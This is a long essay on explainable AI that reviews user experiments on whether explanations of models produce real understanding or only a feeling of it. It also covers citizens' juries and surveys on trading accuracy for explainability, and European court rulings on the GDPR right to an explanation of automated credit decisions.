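| Outcome | Typical measure |
|---|---|
| Felt understanding | Agreement with "I understand how the model works" |
| Satisfaction | A rating of the explanation |
| Trust | A rating, or how closely people follow the model's advice |
| Prediction | Guessing the model's output for a new case |
| Error detection | Departing from the model's output when it is wrong |

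The first three mostly measure plausibility, while prediction tests comprehension. Detecting errors also takes some knowledge of the subject, as Chen and colleagues argued.

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey by Rong and colleagues, who found that user studies often had inconsistent results across trust, usability, understanding and task performance. An explanation can improve one of these outcomes and leave another unchanged or make it worse. Some of the inconsistency may come from treating the outcomes as interchangeable.

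### An apartment-price model that people could read

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments in which laypeople recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price, and only the presentation of the model varied. Some people saw a model that used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others saw one that used all eight. Some could see the model's weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while others saw a black box.

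The model was a weighted sum, so anyone who saw the weights had a completely faithful explanation. Rudin wants institutions to use this kind of model, so it is a good test of whether people benefit from being able to read one.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. After ten practice apartments, they guessed what the model would predict for each new one, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the two-feature model with its weights were the best at guessing its predictions, so laypeople could understand it well enough to do this. But people who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing, behind even those who saw no weights. The researchers noticed this only when they looked back at the data, though it also occurred in their second experiment.

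People who understood the two-feature model didn't make better use of it. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done best to accept its predictions. But people who could read the two-feature model followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box. They reported a quarter of a point more confidence in its predictions on a five-point scale, but this difference didn't reappear in the second experiment.

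#### Missing the model's mistakes

The last apartments in each test were unusual, including an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Because the model added $350,000 for every bathroom, the two extra ones raised its prediction by $700,000, far more than they could plausibly be worth. People who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

The same thing happened in a second experiment, in which 750 people saw prices scaled down to typical American levels. In the third, 1,000 people estimated the price of every apartment before seeing the model. This time, those who saw the weights corrected the mistakes about as well as the others.

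In the fourth experiment, with 800 people, the researchers showed some participants a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These participants corrected the model more, and seeing the weights no longer made a clear difference. Among participants who didn't get the message, those who saw the weights did worse, as before.

The researchers think the weights drew people's attention away from the apartment. They also considered whether a false belief about the model had helped the people who saw a black box. In the first two experiments, these people wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed that its prediction would be low. That guess was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate and may have kept the estimate sensible. But the fourth experiment left out the guessing step and the effect remained, which makes the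 explanation based on attention more likely.

These experiments covered one simple model and one neighbourhood. Neither of the first two found a clear difference in how far people departed from the model for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. The results are most relevant to people who review a model's decisions about others, such as a bank employee who checks refusals. Such an employee might do better to judge the application before seeing the model's score or its reasons. The results are less relevant to applicants, who already know a good deal about their own case.

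### Letting people change the entries

In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested four ways of explaining an algorithm for admitting graduate students. The algorithm used a weighted sum of 15 features, such as test scores, to place each applicant in one of four categories from "strong reject" to "strong accept". The 199 participants were American crowd workers, 70% of whom said they knew little or nothing about algorithms.

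A control group received only a list of the features. The other groups could either browse fixed examples or change an applicant's entries and see the new decision. Within each of these formats, half the groups also saw a bar chart that broke the decision down by feature. Everyone then took a quiz of 12 questions and rated their own understanding from 1 to 7. Averages calculated from the published results are:

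| What people saw | Correct answers | Felt understanding | Extra minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of features only | 4.6 | 4.7 | – |
| Fixed examples | 5.2 | 5.0 | 1.1 |
| Fixed examples and chart | 6.0 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| Changeable entries | 6.9 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| Changeable entries and chart | 7.5 | 5.4 | 7.1 |

People tend to assume that a higher grade average helps an applicant, so a correct answer about grades wouldn't show that they had learned it from the explanation. Cheng and colleagues therefore hid the names of three features in their quiz and asked whether raising each one would help, hurt or make no difference. They also asked which of several changes would help an applicant most, and which category the algorithm would choose.

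Cheng and colleagues' figures show a significant improvement in people's scores for only three of the four interfaces, although they write that all four improved scores significantly. Fixed examples alone added about half a correct answer, which could easily be due to chance. Letting people change the entries helped most, adding about two correct answers compared with fixed examples. Even with the best interface, people got more than a third of the questions about the algorithm wrong, although it only added up its inputs.

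Participants apparently used the interfaces while answering the quiz, so some of those who could change the entries may have looked up answers they couldn't have worked out themselves. This makes the quiz weaker evidence of understanding, but it wouldn't matter much to an applicant, who could look up the same things if the lender provided such a form.

With the chart, people answered about one more question correctly but didn't feel that they understood the algorithm any better. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the chart made people aware of how complicated the algorithm was. Participants with a bachelor's degree also answered about one more question correctly than those without one, but didn't report a better understanding. Those who rated themselves as more familiar with technology reported a better understanding but didn't score higher. The researchers found no evidence that the interfaces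 worked better for people with more education or technical knowledge.

None of the interfaces changed how much people trusted the algorithm. Some participants had objections that a better explanation of the algorithm would not answer. They opposed a machine making the final decision at all, or thought it would miss exceptions that a person would notice. One wanted to argue their case to an admissions officer.

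But a survey of experiments, *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), found that interactive explanations had mixed effects on understanding and performance. It also found that a moderate level of detail could help people understand, which is consistent with the trouble people had with eight weights.

### Feeling that one understands

People often overestimate how well they understand something, which psychologists call the *illusion of explanatory depth*. Someone may feel sure they know how a zip works until they have to describe it. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review for DARPA's XAI programme, cites Rozenblit and Keil's 2002 work on this illusion.

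Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people without technical training who read SHAP scores. They observed 40 people in moderated sessions and tested 107 crowd workers online. Participants used a table of individual decisions and their scores to work out how the model behaved in general. They became less confident in their understanding once the researchers examined it.

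SHAP scores probably lead to this mistake because each one describes a single decision. A reader who has seen negative scores for several low incomes may believe that they know the model's rule for income, although interactions with other features could make the next case quite different. Asking people to apply what they have learned seems a simple way to reveal the problem, and a lender could do this with a question or two below its explanation.

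An explanation may not need any content to gain people's trust. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) gave 30 people a prototype app that recommended meals. One group received real explanations, another received sentences that looked like explanations but contained no information, and a third received none. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. With only about ten people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, but it is a good reason not to treat trust as evidence of understanding.

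#### When feeling and test scores disagree

People don't always overestimate their understanding. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) reports preliminary results in which participants found an explanation of the algorithm's mechanism easier to understand than Shapley scores, but those who saw Shapley scores did better on the test. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), eight people scored higher on one task after using SHAP but said its charts had confused them badly. One complained of "too many bars and numbers". The charts had long bars even when every feature had contributed little, so people had to keep checking the scale.

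*Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) provides similar evidence for loans. Meza Martínez and colleagues showed non-experts SHAP explanations based on German credit data. The participants found the explanations complex and hard to understand. They considered them informative once they had understood them, but a loan applicant who gives up on a chart too early would not reach that point.

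More seriously, readers can understand what an explanation states and still draw false conclusions from it. The preliminary study found that feature scores led people to believe they knew enough to change an outcome. They were wrong because the scores didn't show what would happen at other values. An applicant would make the same mistake by assuming that an income score of −17 means changing their income would gain them 17 points.

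*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) reports that people over-interpret information an explanation leaves unspecified. How easy participants found an explanation to understand matched how well they understood the information it stated. So a feeling of understanding may be a fair guide to whether someone has read an explanation correctly, but a poor guide to whether the conclusions they draw from it are right.

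Counterfactual explanations did worse in these two studies than their simplicity suggests. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, participants found them harder to understand than feature scores and not detailed enough. In the preliminary study, they were the only type that didn't significantly improve understanding, and they made people worse at generalising to other cases. The study's researchers suspect that counterfactuals draw attention to whatever the reader could change and away from the rest of the model.

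But these results are less discouraging for someone who wants to contest one decision. The applicant with the outdated file would only need to recognise that the bank's figure was wrong, and neither study appears to have tested whether people can do that.

### Specialists make mistakes too

Data scientists also misread explanations, which suggests that a lack of technical skill is not the only cause. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists using two interpretability tools, SHAP and an additive model with its curves, and surveyed another 197. Many participants trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Some took the existence of a chart as a sign that the model was ready to use.

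These people worked with models for a living and had the skills that Burrell's remedy of education would provide. Knowing how a model works in general evidently doesn't tell someone what a particular chart means. Krishna and colleagues similarly found that practitioners used intuition to choose between conflicting explanations. Ehsan and colleagues (2024) found that people with and without a background in AI both had unwarranted faith in explanations that contained numbers, according to a summary in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026).

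Knowledge of the subject may matter more than knowledge of AI. Ford and Keane had 96 people judge a neural network's readings of handwritten digits, which were explained with similar examples. Some digits were familiar and others were from Kannada, a southern Indian language with its own numerals. People who didn't know the numerals differed sharply from the others in how long they took, whether they thought the network was right, and how helpful they found the explanations. The network and the type of explanation were comparable, so the difference came mostly from what participants already knew.

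Explanations help most when people can check them against something in front of them. Truss and colleagues cite experiments by Senoner and colleagues in which factory inspectors looked for defects in circuit boards. A heat map showed where the model had found something unusual. The inspectors' accuracy, averaged over good and faulty boards, rose from 88.6% to 96.3%, and they worked just as fast. They could see for themselves whether a part was missing from the marked area, so the heat map didn't need to explain the model completely.

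Subject knowledge can also reduce the need for an explanation. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) reviewed 37 studies in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* and report that specialists rely less on explanations of single decisions because they can often decide from the raw data. A doctor who has read the patient's file, for example, may learn little from a list of feature scores. They also found many contradictory results, such as on whether counterfactuals increase trust or only add to the reader's workload. They attribute this partly to studies that don't say what their participants know or that test people who would never use the system.

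### Explanations written by language models

Truss and colleagues tested how people respond when a language model explains an XAI chart in words. In August 2026 they showed 128 people seven charts, including LIME and SHAP charts and a heat map. Each person saw every chart once on its own and once with an explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol.

With the explanation, people's average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale. Trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. The gains appeared with all seven charts and were largest among people who rarely used XAI tools. An earlier run with 63 other people and an older model, GPT-4o, gave similar results.

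The experiment had no test of comprehension. Truss and colleagues accept that the explanations may have helped people understand the charts or may only have given them the illusion of understanding, and that their data fit both possibilities. Three details of the study make me doubt that the whole gain was real understanding:

- The language model had instructions to mention any improvement in accuracy from the original research. The text about circuit boards told readers that heat maps had made inspectors more accurate, which would increase trust even if they learned nothing about the chart.
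- People spent only about 5% longer on pages with the added text, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations had six parts, so many readers probably skimmed them.
- Only 75 of the 128 participants passed all three attention checks, although the gains were about the same size among those who did.

The sample also wasn't typical of the public. Nearly 60% said they used XAI tools at least once a week, and 95% used AI that often. Most loan applicants would probably find the charts even more confusing than these participants did.

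#### Reasons about the review or about the model

Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, compared two explanations of why a program had labelled a product review as fake or genuine. One highlighted the words that had most influenced a classifier. The other was a short list of reasons written by ChatGPT, such as the reviewer having bought the same toy as a Christmas present for a daughter and a birthday present for a son.

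The researchers first interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake reviews, then told ChatGPT to reason with the same clues. In the main experiment, 166 people compared highlighting with written reasons for six reviews, on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (written reasons much better). The written reasons scored 1.31 for understandability, 1.22 for trust and 1.04 for persuasiveness. Many participants called the highlighting confusing or arbitrary, and one asked for a note next to each word saying why it was relevant.

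The preference is clear, but the two explanations came from different systems. The highlighted words came from a specialised classifier, while ChatGPT judged each review itself and explained its own judgment. ChatGPT was prompted to write a "convincing, trustworthy explanation" using the clues people look for, without trying to describe how any program had reached its decision. Naveed and colleagues consider the highlighting more faithful, but they didn't measure how faithful either explanation was.

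The written reasons were about the review, so readers could check them against it. This helps someone deciding whether to believe the review, but not someone who wants to know whether the classifier relies on irrelevant words, the problem LIME revealed with "Posting". The study also included only reviews that ChatGPT had classified correctly, so it doesn't show whether readers would have noticed a convincing argument for a wrong answer. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* reports that explanations made of rules or examples often increased people's reliance on a system's predictions even when the predictions were wrong.

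The ratings also suggest that asking people how well they understand an explanation may not measure understanding at all. Naveed and colleagues asked separately about understandability, satisfaction, trust and help with the decision. The correlation between understandability and satisfaction was 0.99 (1 is a perfect correlation), and most of the others were nearly as high. Participants seem to have formed one overall opinion of each explanation and repeated it in answer to every question. If this is common, many studies that report better understanding have instead found that people liked the explanation.

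### Crowd workers and people with something to lose

Most participants in these experiments were crowd workers, and none of them had received the decision they were reading about. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid a fixed fee, so a careful answer earned no more than a careless one, but Cheng and colleagues paid a bonus of up to $3 for correct answers. Someone who has just been refused a mortgage has far more reason to read an explanation closely than these participants had.

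Testing crowd workers instead of applicants probably matters less for comparisons between explanations than for measuring how well people understand them overall. If changeable entries helped crowd workers more than fixed examples did, they may well help applicants too. But applicants might score higher than the crowd workers' average of 7.5 correct answers out of 12, since they might spend an hour on the form instead of a few minutes. They might also score lower, because crowd workers are used to online forms and often well educated, and because a refusal is upsetting. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which 51% of workers on Mechanical Turk had at least a bachelor's degree.

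Crowd workers in these experiments also had different tasks from people applying to a bank. They mostly predicted a model's output or rated explanations of its decisions, in both cases for strangers. An applicant wants to know whether the bank has the right facts and what would change the result. They might spot an error in their file at once, even if they would fail a quiz on the model.

A closer test would use people's own records. Researchers could ask volunteers for their real income and debts, put a mistake into some of the files, and vary the type of explanation each person gets for the resulting decision. They could then count how many people found the mistake in their file, and how many people with correct files appealed against a figure anyway.

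## Surveys, interviews and citizens' juries on what people want explained

The experiments measured only what people learned from an explanation. In February 2019, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, and a patient safety research centre in Manchester asked two citizens' juries whether people wanted explanations and how much accuracy they would give up to get them. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports that the answers depended heavily on what the AI was deciding.

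### Two citizens' juries

A citizens' jury is a group of ordinary people who spend several days hearing evidence about a policy question, then discuss it and vote. It takes far longer than an opinion poll, but the jurors know something about the subject by the time they vote.

These two juries, in Manchester and Coventry, had 18 members each. The organisers selected them from 451 applicants to resemble the English population in age, gender, ethnicity and education, and to have a similar range of views on automated decisions. Jurors received £500 for the five days. They first heard from four experts: one explained the trade-off between accuracy and explanation, one explained the law, one argued for accuracy and one for explanations. They then considered four uses of AI and chose between three imaginary systems for each:

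- System A is right 75% of the time, and people can trace its reasoning from start to finish.
- System B is right 85% of the time, and people can see which factors matter but not how.
- System C is right 95% of the time and gives no explanation.

| Use of AI | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
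| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The juries voted similarly except on job applicants. The Manchester jury split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose B. With groups this small, a few persuasive speakers could account for the difference.

In the medical cases, jurors thought accuracy would save lives and avoid wasting kidneys. They also thought a patient could do little with an explanation. As one put it, when you win the lottery "you just need to know that you won". By contrast, they thought a rejected job applicant could use feedback to do better next time, and an offender could learn what to work on. Jurors also worried more about bias in these two cases, and thought explanations would help people find and challenge it. They saw accuracy as less important in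 recruitment because there might not be one best person for the job.

According to the ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019), no juror concluded that AI decisions need an explanation in every context. Only one juror wanted AI to explain decisions that a human would not normally explain. The jurors did not consider loans, but a refused loan resembles a rejected job application in most of the ways they mentioned.

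#### How the organisers set up the choice

The witnesses may have influenced the votes. In the medical cases, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and from someone who supports people after a stroke. In the other two cases, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, but not from anyone who had been subject to a decision. Industry representatives who later discussed the results with the ICO wondered whether jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined being the patient with the wrong diagnosis.

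The choice also involved a larger accuracy gap than many real ones. Moving from A to C cuts errors by 80%, from 25 in 100 to 5. On TabArena's tabular data, the best model's error was on average 21% lower than that of the EBM, which people can read. That reduction would take 25 errors to about 20. Shortlisting applicants and selecting offenders often involve tabular data, so some jurors who chose C might have kept the explanation if they had seen a more typical gap. The ICO acknowledges that the trade-off may be a false one, but it wanted a clear choice to show how much jurors valued explanations.

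When the organisers asked what else would build confidence in AI decisions, 40% of the jurors' suggestions involved education or raising awareness, as did six of the ten they ranked highest. Education is also Burrell's remedy for technical illiteracy.

### The same choice without the jury

For *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* (2025), Hunsicker, König and Langer offered 468 people online the same three levels of accuracy and explanation. Each participant imagined choosing a system for an organisation to use in one of four areas: diagnosing an eye disease, hiring, credit scoring or criminal justice. The study took about seven minutes.

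People again favoured accuracy more in medicine, but the difference was much smaller than among the jurors. The published regression implies that about 43% chose the most accurate system in medicine and about 30% in each of the other areas. Among the jurors, the figures were around 90% for the medical cases and 24% for the others. The difference may have been smaller because an eye disease seemed less urgent than a stroke, or because days of evidence and discussion gave the jurors firmer views, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell.

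Half of the participants saw error rates of 25%, 15% and 5% instead of accuracy rates. This had no clear effect on which system they chose, although people who saw accuracy rates trusted their chosen system slightly more. Participants who liked to explore how technical systems work were more likely to choose an explainable one, while those who tended to trust technical systems were more likely to choose an accurate one. So the people most willing to give up accuracy for an explanation may be those who need the least help understanding it.

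### What the public says in surveys

Representative surveys seem to contradict the juries. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) surveyed 3,513 UK residents in late 2024. It found that 62% thought an explanation should always accompany an AI decision, while only 8% thought accuracy was more important.

Much of the disagreement comes from the answers on offer. The report on the previous survey, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), prints them in full:

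| Answer, shortened | Share in the earlier survey |
|---|---|
| Accuracy matters more than an explanation | 10% |
| Sometimes explain, even if that makes the decision less accurate | 26% |
| Always explain, even if that makes all decisions less accurate | 22% |
| Humans, not computers, should always decide and be able to explain | 31% |

People who chose the last answer wanted explanations but did not want AI to make the decisions. In the newer survey, 37% chose it, and the 62% apparently includes them, because the shares would otherwise add up to more than 100%. So only about a quarter of the public wanted AI to make decisions and always explain them. A juror who preferred accuracy for strokes and explanations for offenders would probably have chosen "sometimes".

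The question also left out what the AI would be used for and how much accuracy would be lost by requiring an explanation. When the Ada Lovelace Institute asked about particular uses, the answers were closer to the juries' views. It found that 54% of people worried about a lack of transparency in decisions when AI assessed loans or welfare claims, compared with 41% when it assessed the risk of cancer from a scan.

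Only 24% of people had heard of AI that assesses whether someone will repay a loan, and 18% had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for benefits. BritainThinks, a research agency that studied public views on governing AI, also found that people struggled to be specific about complex uses because they knew so little about them. Their views on transparency depended on how risky they thought a use was. People who first learn about a system from a survey question may well answer differently once it has been used to refuse them a loan or benefits.

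The 2024 survey also asked what would make people more comfortable with AI. Respondents could choose several answers, and 72% chose laws and regulation, 65% chose procedures for appealing against decisions, and 61% chose information about how AI had reached decisions about them. The applicant with the outdated file needs an explanation to find the error and an appeal to get it corrected.

The 61% shows demand for information, but not that people could use it correctly, which was often a problem in the admissions experiment.

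### Wanting an explanation and giving one up

People who consider explanations important may still give them up. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and UK. In one set of questions, people rated how important it was that they could understand an AI, even if it performed accurately. Representative samples in both countries gave an average rating of about 3.7 out of 5 across 20 uses. In an experiment with different versions of the same decision, explanations mattered more to people when the stakes were high or when resources such as vaccines were scarce.

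The researchers then asked other participants to position a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was the reverse. On average, people favoured accuracy, and did so more strongly when stakes were high or resources scarce. Depending on the question asked, a pollster could therefore find that people especially want explanations for serious decisions or that they are especially willing to do without them.

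The preference for accuracy was modest, and answers varied widely. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions may have exaggerated the preference by defining accuracy as making fewer mistakes. One end of the slider also represented an AI that was "not at all accurate", which would be useless however well its decisions were explained. The result is therefore a poor guide to whether people would accept a slightly less accurate model that they could understand.

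The University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens' acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness* reports similar evidence on AI in government services such as permit applications, where cost and accuracy appeared to influence respondents more than transparency did.

### What the people who build and use AI say

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at roughly thirty organisations. They found that most explanations in use went to machine-learning engineers, who used them to debug models, rather than to the people the models affected. The interviews predate the spread of chatbots that can easily write an explanation for anyone, so they can't show who receives most explanations in 2026.

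In March 2019, the ICO heard from 57 participants at three discussions, one for data scientists, one for senior executives, and one for lawyers, consultants and data protection officers. Of these participants, 43 came from private companies. Some executives said that organisations used technical difficulty as an excuse for not explaining decisions, when the real obstacle was cost. Participants also worried that too much detail could make customers distrustful, reveal trade secrets or other people's data, or help people game the system.

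Data scientists thought an explanation should truthfully justify a decision, not misrepresent the reasons to placate the person affected. One participant in their group also warned that people who knew more about their rights might exercise them more often, which some organisations would not welcome. An organisation that is technically able to explain its decisions may therefore still prefer that few people ask it to.

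Professionals who use AI have their own reasons for wanting explanations. Doctors, for example, have to answer for their decisions, while patients are used to relying on someone else's judgment. Even jurors who accepted an unexplained kidney match expected a doctor to tell the patient and answer questions. In a survey of 170 physicians by Diprose and colleagues, cited by van der Veer and colleagues, 88% preferred explainable AI. The question didn't ask them to give up any accuracy for it, so the result doesn't show that doctors disagree with the jurors.

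### Needs by audience

Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, sort the people who need explanations into four groups, much as Zednik did for the loan-scoring system:

| Audience | Knowledge of the subject | Technical knowledge | What they need an explanation for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Low | High | Finding faults and improving the model |
| Auditors and compliance officers | Medium | Medium | Checking fairness, reliability and compliance with rules |
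| Professionals using the system | High | Low | Making decisions with the help of its output |
| People decided about | Low | Low | Understanding, contesting or trusting a decision |

The groups come from earlier literature, not new interviews. They are useful for choosing a method, but the "low" subject knowledge in the last row is misleading, since the applicant with the outdated file knew more about the debt than the bank did. Explanations for this group should state the facts behind a decision so people can check them.

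Jurors wanted explanations to help people improve, challenge a decision or detect bias. A single counterfactual can help with the first two, but detecting bias is a job for an auditor. The right explanation can also vary within a group. For example, a patient who has just had a stroke may want a quick diagnosis first and reasons later.

### Do researchers build explanations for themselves?

Critics often say that XAI researchers design explanations for people like themselves. Dhar and colleagues' recommendations support this. Of six families of methods, they recommend only one, counterfactual explanations, for professionals or the people a decision is about. They recommend the other five, which include LIME, SHAP and sparse autoencoders, for developers, auditors or both.

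Research meant to serve users can also leave out the people affected by a model's decisions. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* proposes a bank of 112 questions that explanations should answer. The bank covers data scientists, data analysts and subject-matter experts, but has no separate group for people such as loan applicants or patients. Ziadeh and Knoche limited their review to users who make decisions about other people or their surroundings, such as teachers and clinicians. Even for these professionals, they found that too many studies used tasks without a realistic context.

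But the charge is too broad, because DARPA designed its programme for analysts and operators, and many of the user evaluations that Peixoto and colleagues reviewed involved laypeople. Tools that help engineers find faults can also benefit the public. More accurately, researchers have paid most attention to people who work with AI, and have often used crowd workers as substitutes for the people it is used to assess.

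Asking those people directly would help, but they need to be asked more than whether they want an explanation. The organisers of the 2019 juries did not ask what an explanation should contain, what form it should take or whether it should come before or after the decision. The ICO accepted that organisations therefore could not use the results to decide what to say to the people affected.

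## What the law requires and what people are told

The law already requires many companies that use AI to assess people to give them an explanation, although researchers have not settled what an explanation should contain. In Europe, the leading judgment on this duty is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It interprets the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Goodman and Flaxman had matched to Burrell's three barriers nine years earlier.

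### A phone contract for €10 a month

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells such assessments. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to this information when a fully automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

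Dun & Bradstreet appealed, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It had sent CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. The court held that this information did not let her understand how the company had arrived at the score. Dun & Bradstreet sent her nothing further, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the company had done enough.

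CK went back to court, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what the company owed her. The expert listed four things:

- the personal data behind the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that the formula had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list the scores it had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after the customer's, so that she could check the explanation. She had good reason to check it, because the score she had received showed very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal had apparently found her unable to pay €10 a month. The "equal weighting" explanation was easy to understand, but it may have described a different calculation from the one used to refuse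 her the contract.

### A ruling that requires both aims

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what Article 15 of the GDPR requires. On 27 February 2025 the Court answered that the article gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". In 2017, Luciano Floridi and two of the inventors of counterfactual explanations, Wachter and Mittelstadt, had argued that the GDPR contained no such right.

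The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a concise and intelligible form. The Court requires the explanation to be both faithful to what the company did and comprehensible to the person. Sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The formula on the expert's list would therefore not have been an adequate explanation by itself, although the ruling does not forbid companies to provide formulas. A company also cannot refuse to give an explanation on the grounds that its calculation is too complex.

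The Court reached this result partly by comparing translations of the GDPR. Where the English text has "meaningful", the Dutch has a word for "useful", the Romanian one for "relevant" and the Spanish one for "significant". The German and English words can also mean that the information is easy to understand. The Court treated these meanings as complementary.

The ruling does not require a company to test its explanation on readers. In practice, a judge or an official will read the text and decide whether it seems clear. The experiments with SHAP charts and visible weights suggest that this is a weak test, because people can find an explanation clear and still draw false conclusions from it.

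#### Why the Court suggested describing different data

The Court added that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is very close to a counterfactual explanation. The Court did not argue for this suggestion separately, but it follows naturally from the main purpose the Court gave Article 15, which is to help people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. A statement about different data is short, concerns the person's own case, and shows which facts are worth disputing. If Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that she would have passed with a different address, she could have checked whether the address on file was current or objected to its use.

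A single sentence of this kind would probably not satisfy the whole ruling. The person must also be able to understand which of their data the company used and, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. A counterfactual about CK's address might be true but leave out her sex and date of birth.

#### Trade secrets and the missing check

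A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must now hand that part to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would endanger a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule.

This procedure resembles the confidential inspection that Burrell proposed, but here the inspector decides what to disclose. The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must receive enough information to verify the explanation, and the Court gave her less than the expert had proposed. She can check her personal data, because another part of Article 15 entitles her to see them. If the phone company received a different profile from the one she saw, Dun & Bradstreet must give her access to it and explain the difference. The Court did not say that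 she must be able to recalculate the score, so she may still have to take the company's word that its explanation is faithful.

### What courts and regulators have done since

Within two weeks, the Austrian authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), sent the financial services trade association a notice saying that a general description of credit scoring would probably not be enough and that a reply must deal with the individual's own case. It repeated the suggestion about different data and warned that it could fine companies that failed to comply.

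Several later cases concern companies that sell scores but leave the final decision to someone else. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice had ruled that a score itself counts as an automated decision if the recipient's action depends heavily on it. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* describes an agency that denied making automated decisions. An Austrian court rejected this defence because other companies relied substantially on the agency's scores.

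On 19 November 2025, the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden in Germany ruled in the case of a consumer whose loan application had failed after SCHUFA gave them a credit score of 85.96%. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that SCHUFA had not explained which factors produced the score or how much each one counted. The court required the data protection authority to make SCHUFA explain this.

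Hamburg's data protection authority has gone further and fined a financial company €492,000. The company had automatically rejected credit card applications and sent boilerplate to the applicants when they asked why, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000* (2025), by the law firm Clyde & Co, notes that these applicants had good credit.

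The Austrian authority also found that the credit agency KSV1870 broke the law by automatically calculating and passing on a person's score, and by failing to give them understandable information about the logic behind it, in a decision published by the privacy organisation noyb (2025). The authority was more favourable to the energy supplier that used KSV1870's scores, accepting that it needed automation. PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful* reports that the supplier received 6,000 to 10,000 applications a month and argued that checking them by hand, at half an hour each, would take about 18 full-time employees. A company of that size is unlikely to write its explanations by hand either, so their quality will depend on the program that generates them.

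#### The person must first show that there was a decision

Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has since limited who can use the right. In April 2021 a man asked a credit agency for the information it held on him. Two years earlier, a mail-order company had looked up his score, which it could use to automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments. A lower court held that the agency owed him an explanation because scores like his were decisive in how such companies treated customers.

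On 11 June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that judgment. It held that the possibility of an automated decision is not enough. The lower court should have established that someone actually made a decision about this man, that the score heavily influenced the decision, and that the decision affected him significantly.

The requirement is understandable, since there must be a decision to explain. But a customer who is not offered payment by invoice at an online checkout may never learn that a score was the reason. They would have to find evidence of the decision before asking how it was made. The man's request was more than five years old, and the courts had still not settled whether he was entitled to an answer.

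#### What the companies actually sent

These cases began with complaints or investigations, so they do not show how often companies reply well. Some people received a remark about equal weighting, generic text, boilerplate, or a denial that any automated decision had been made.

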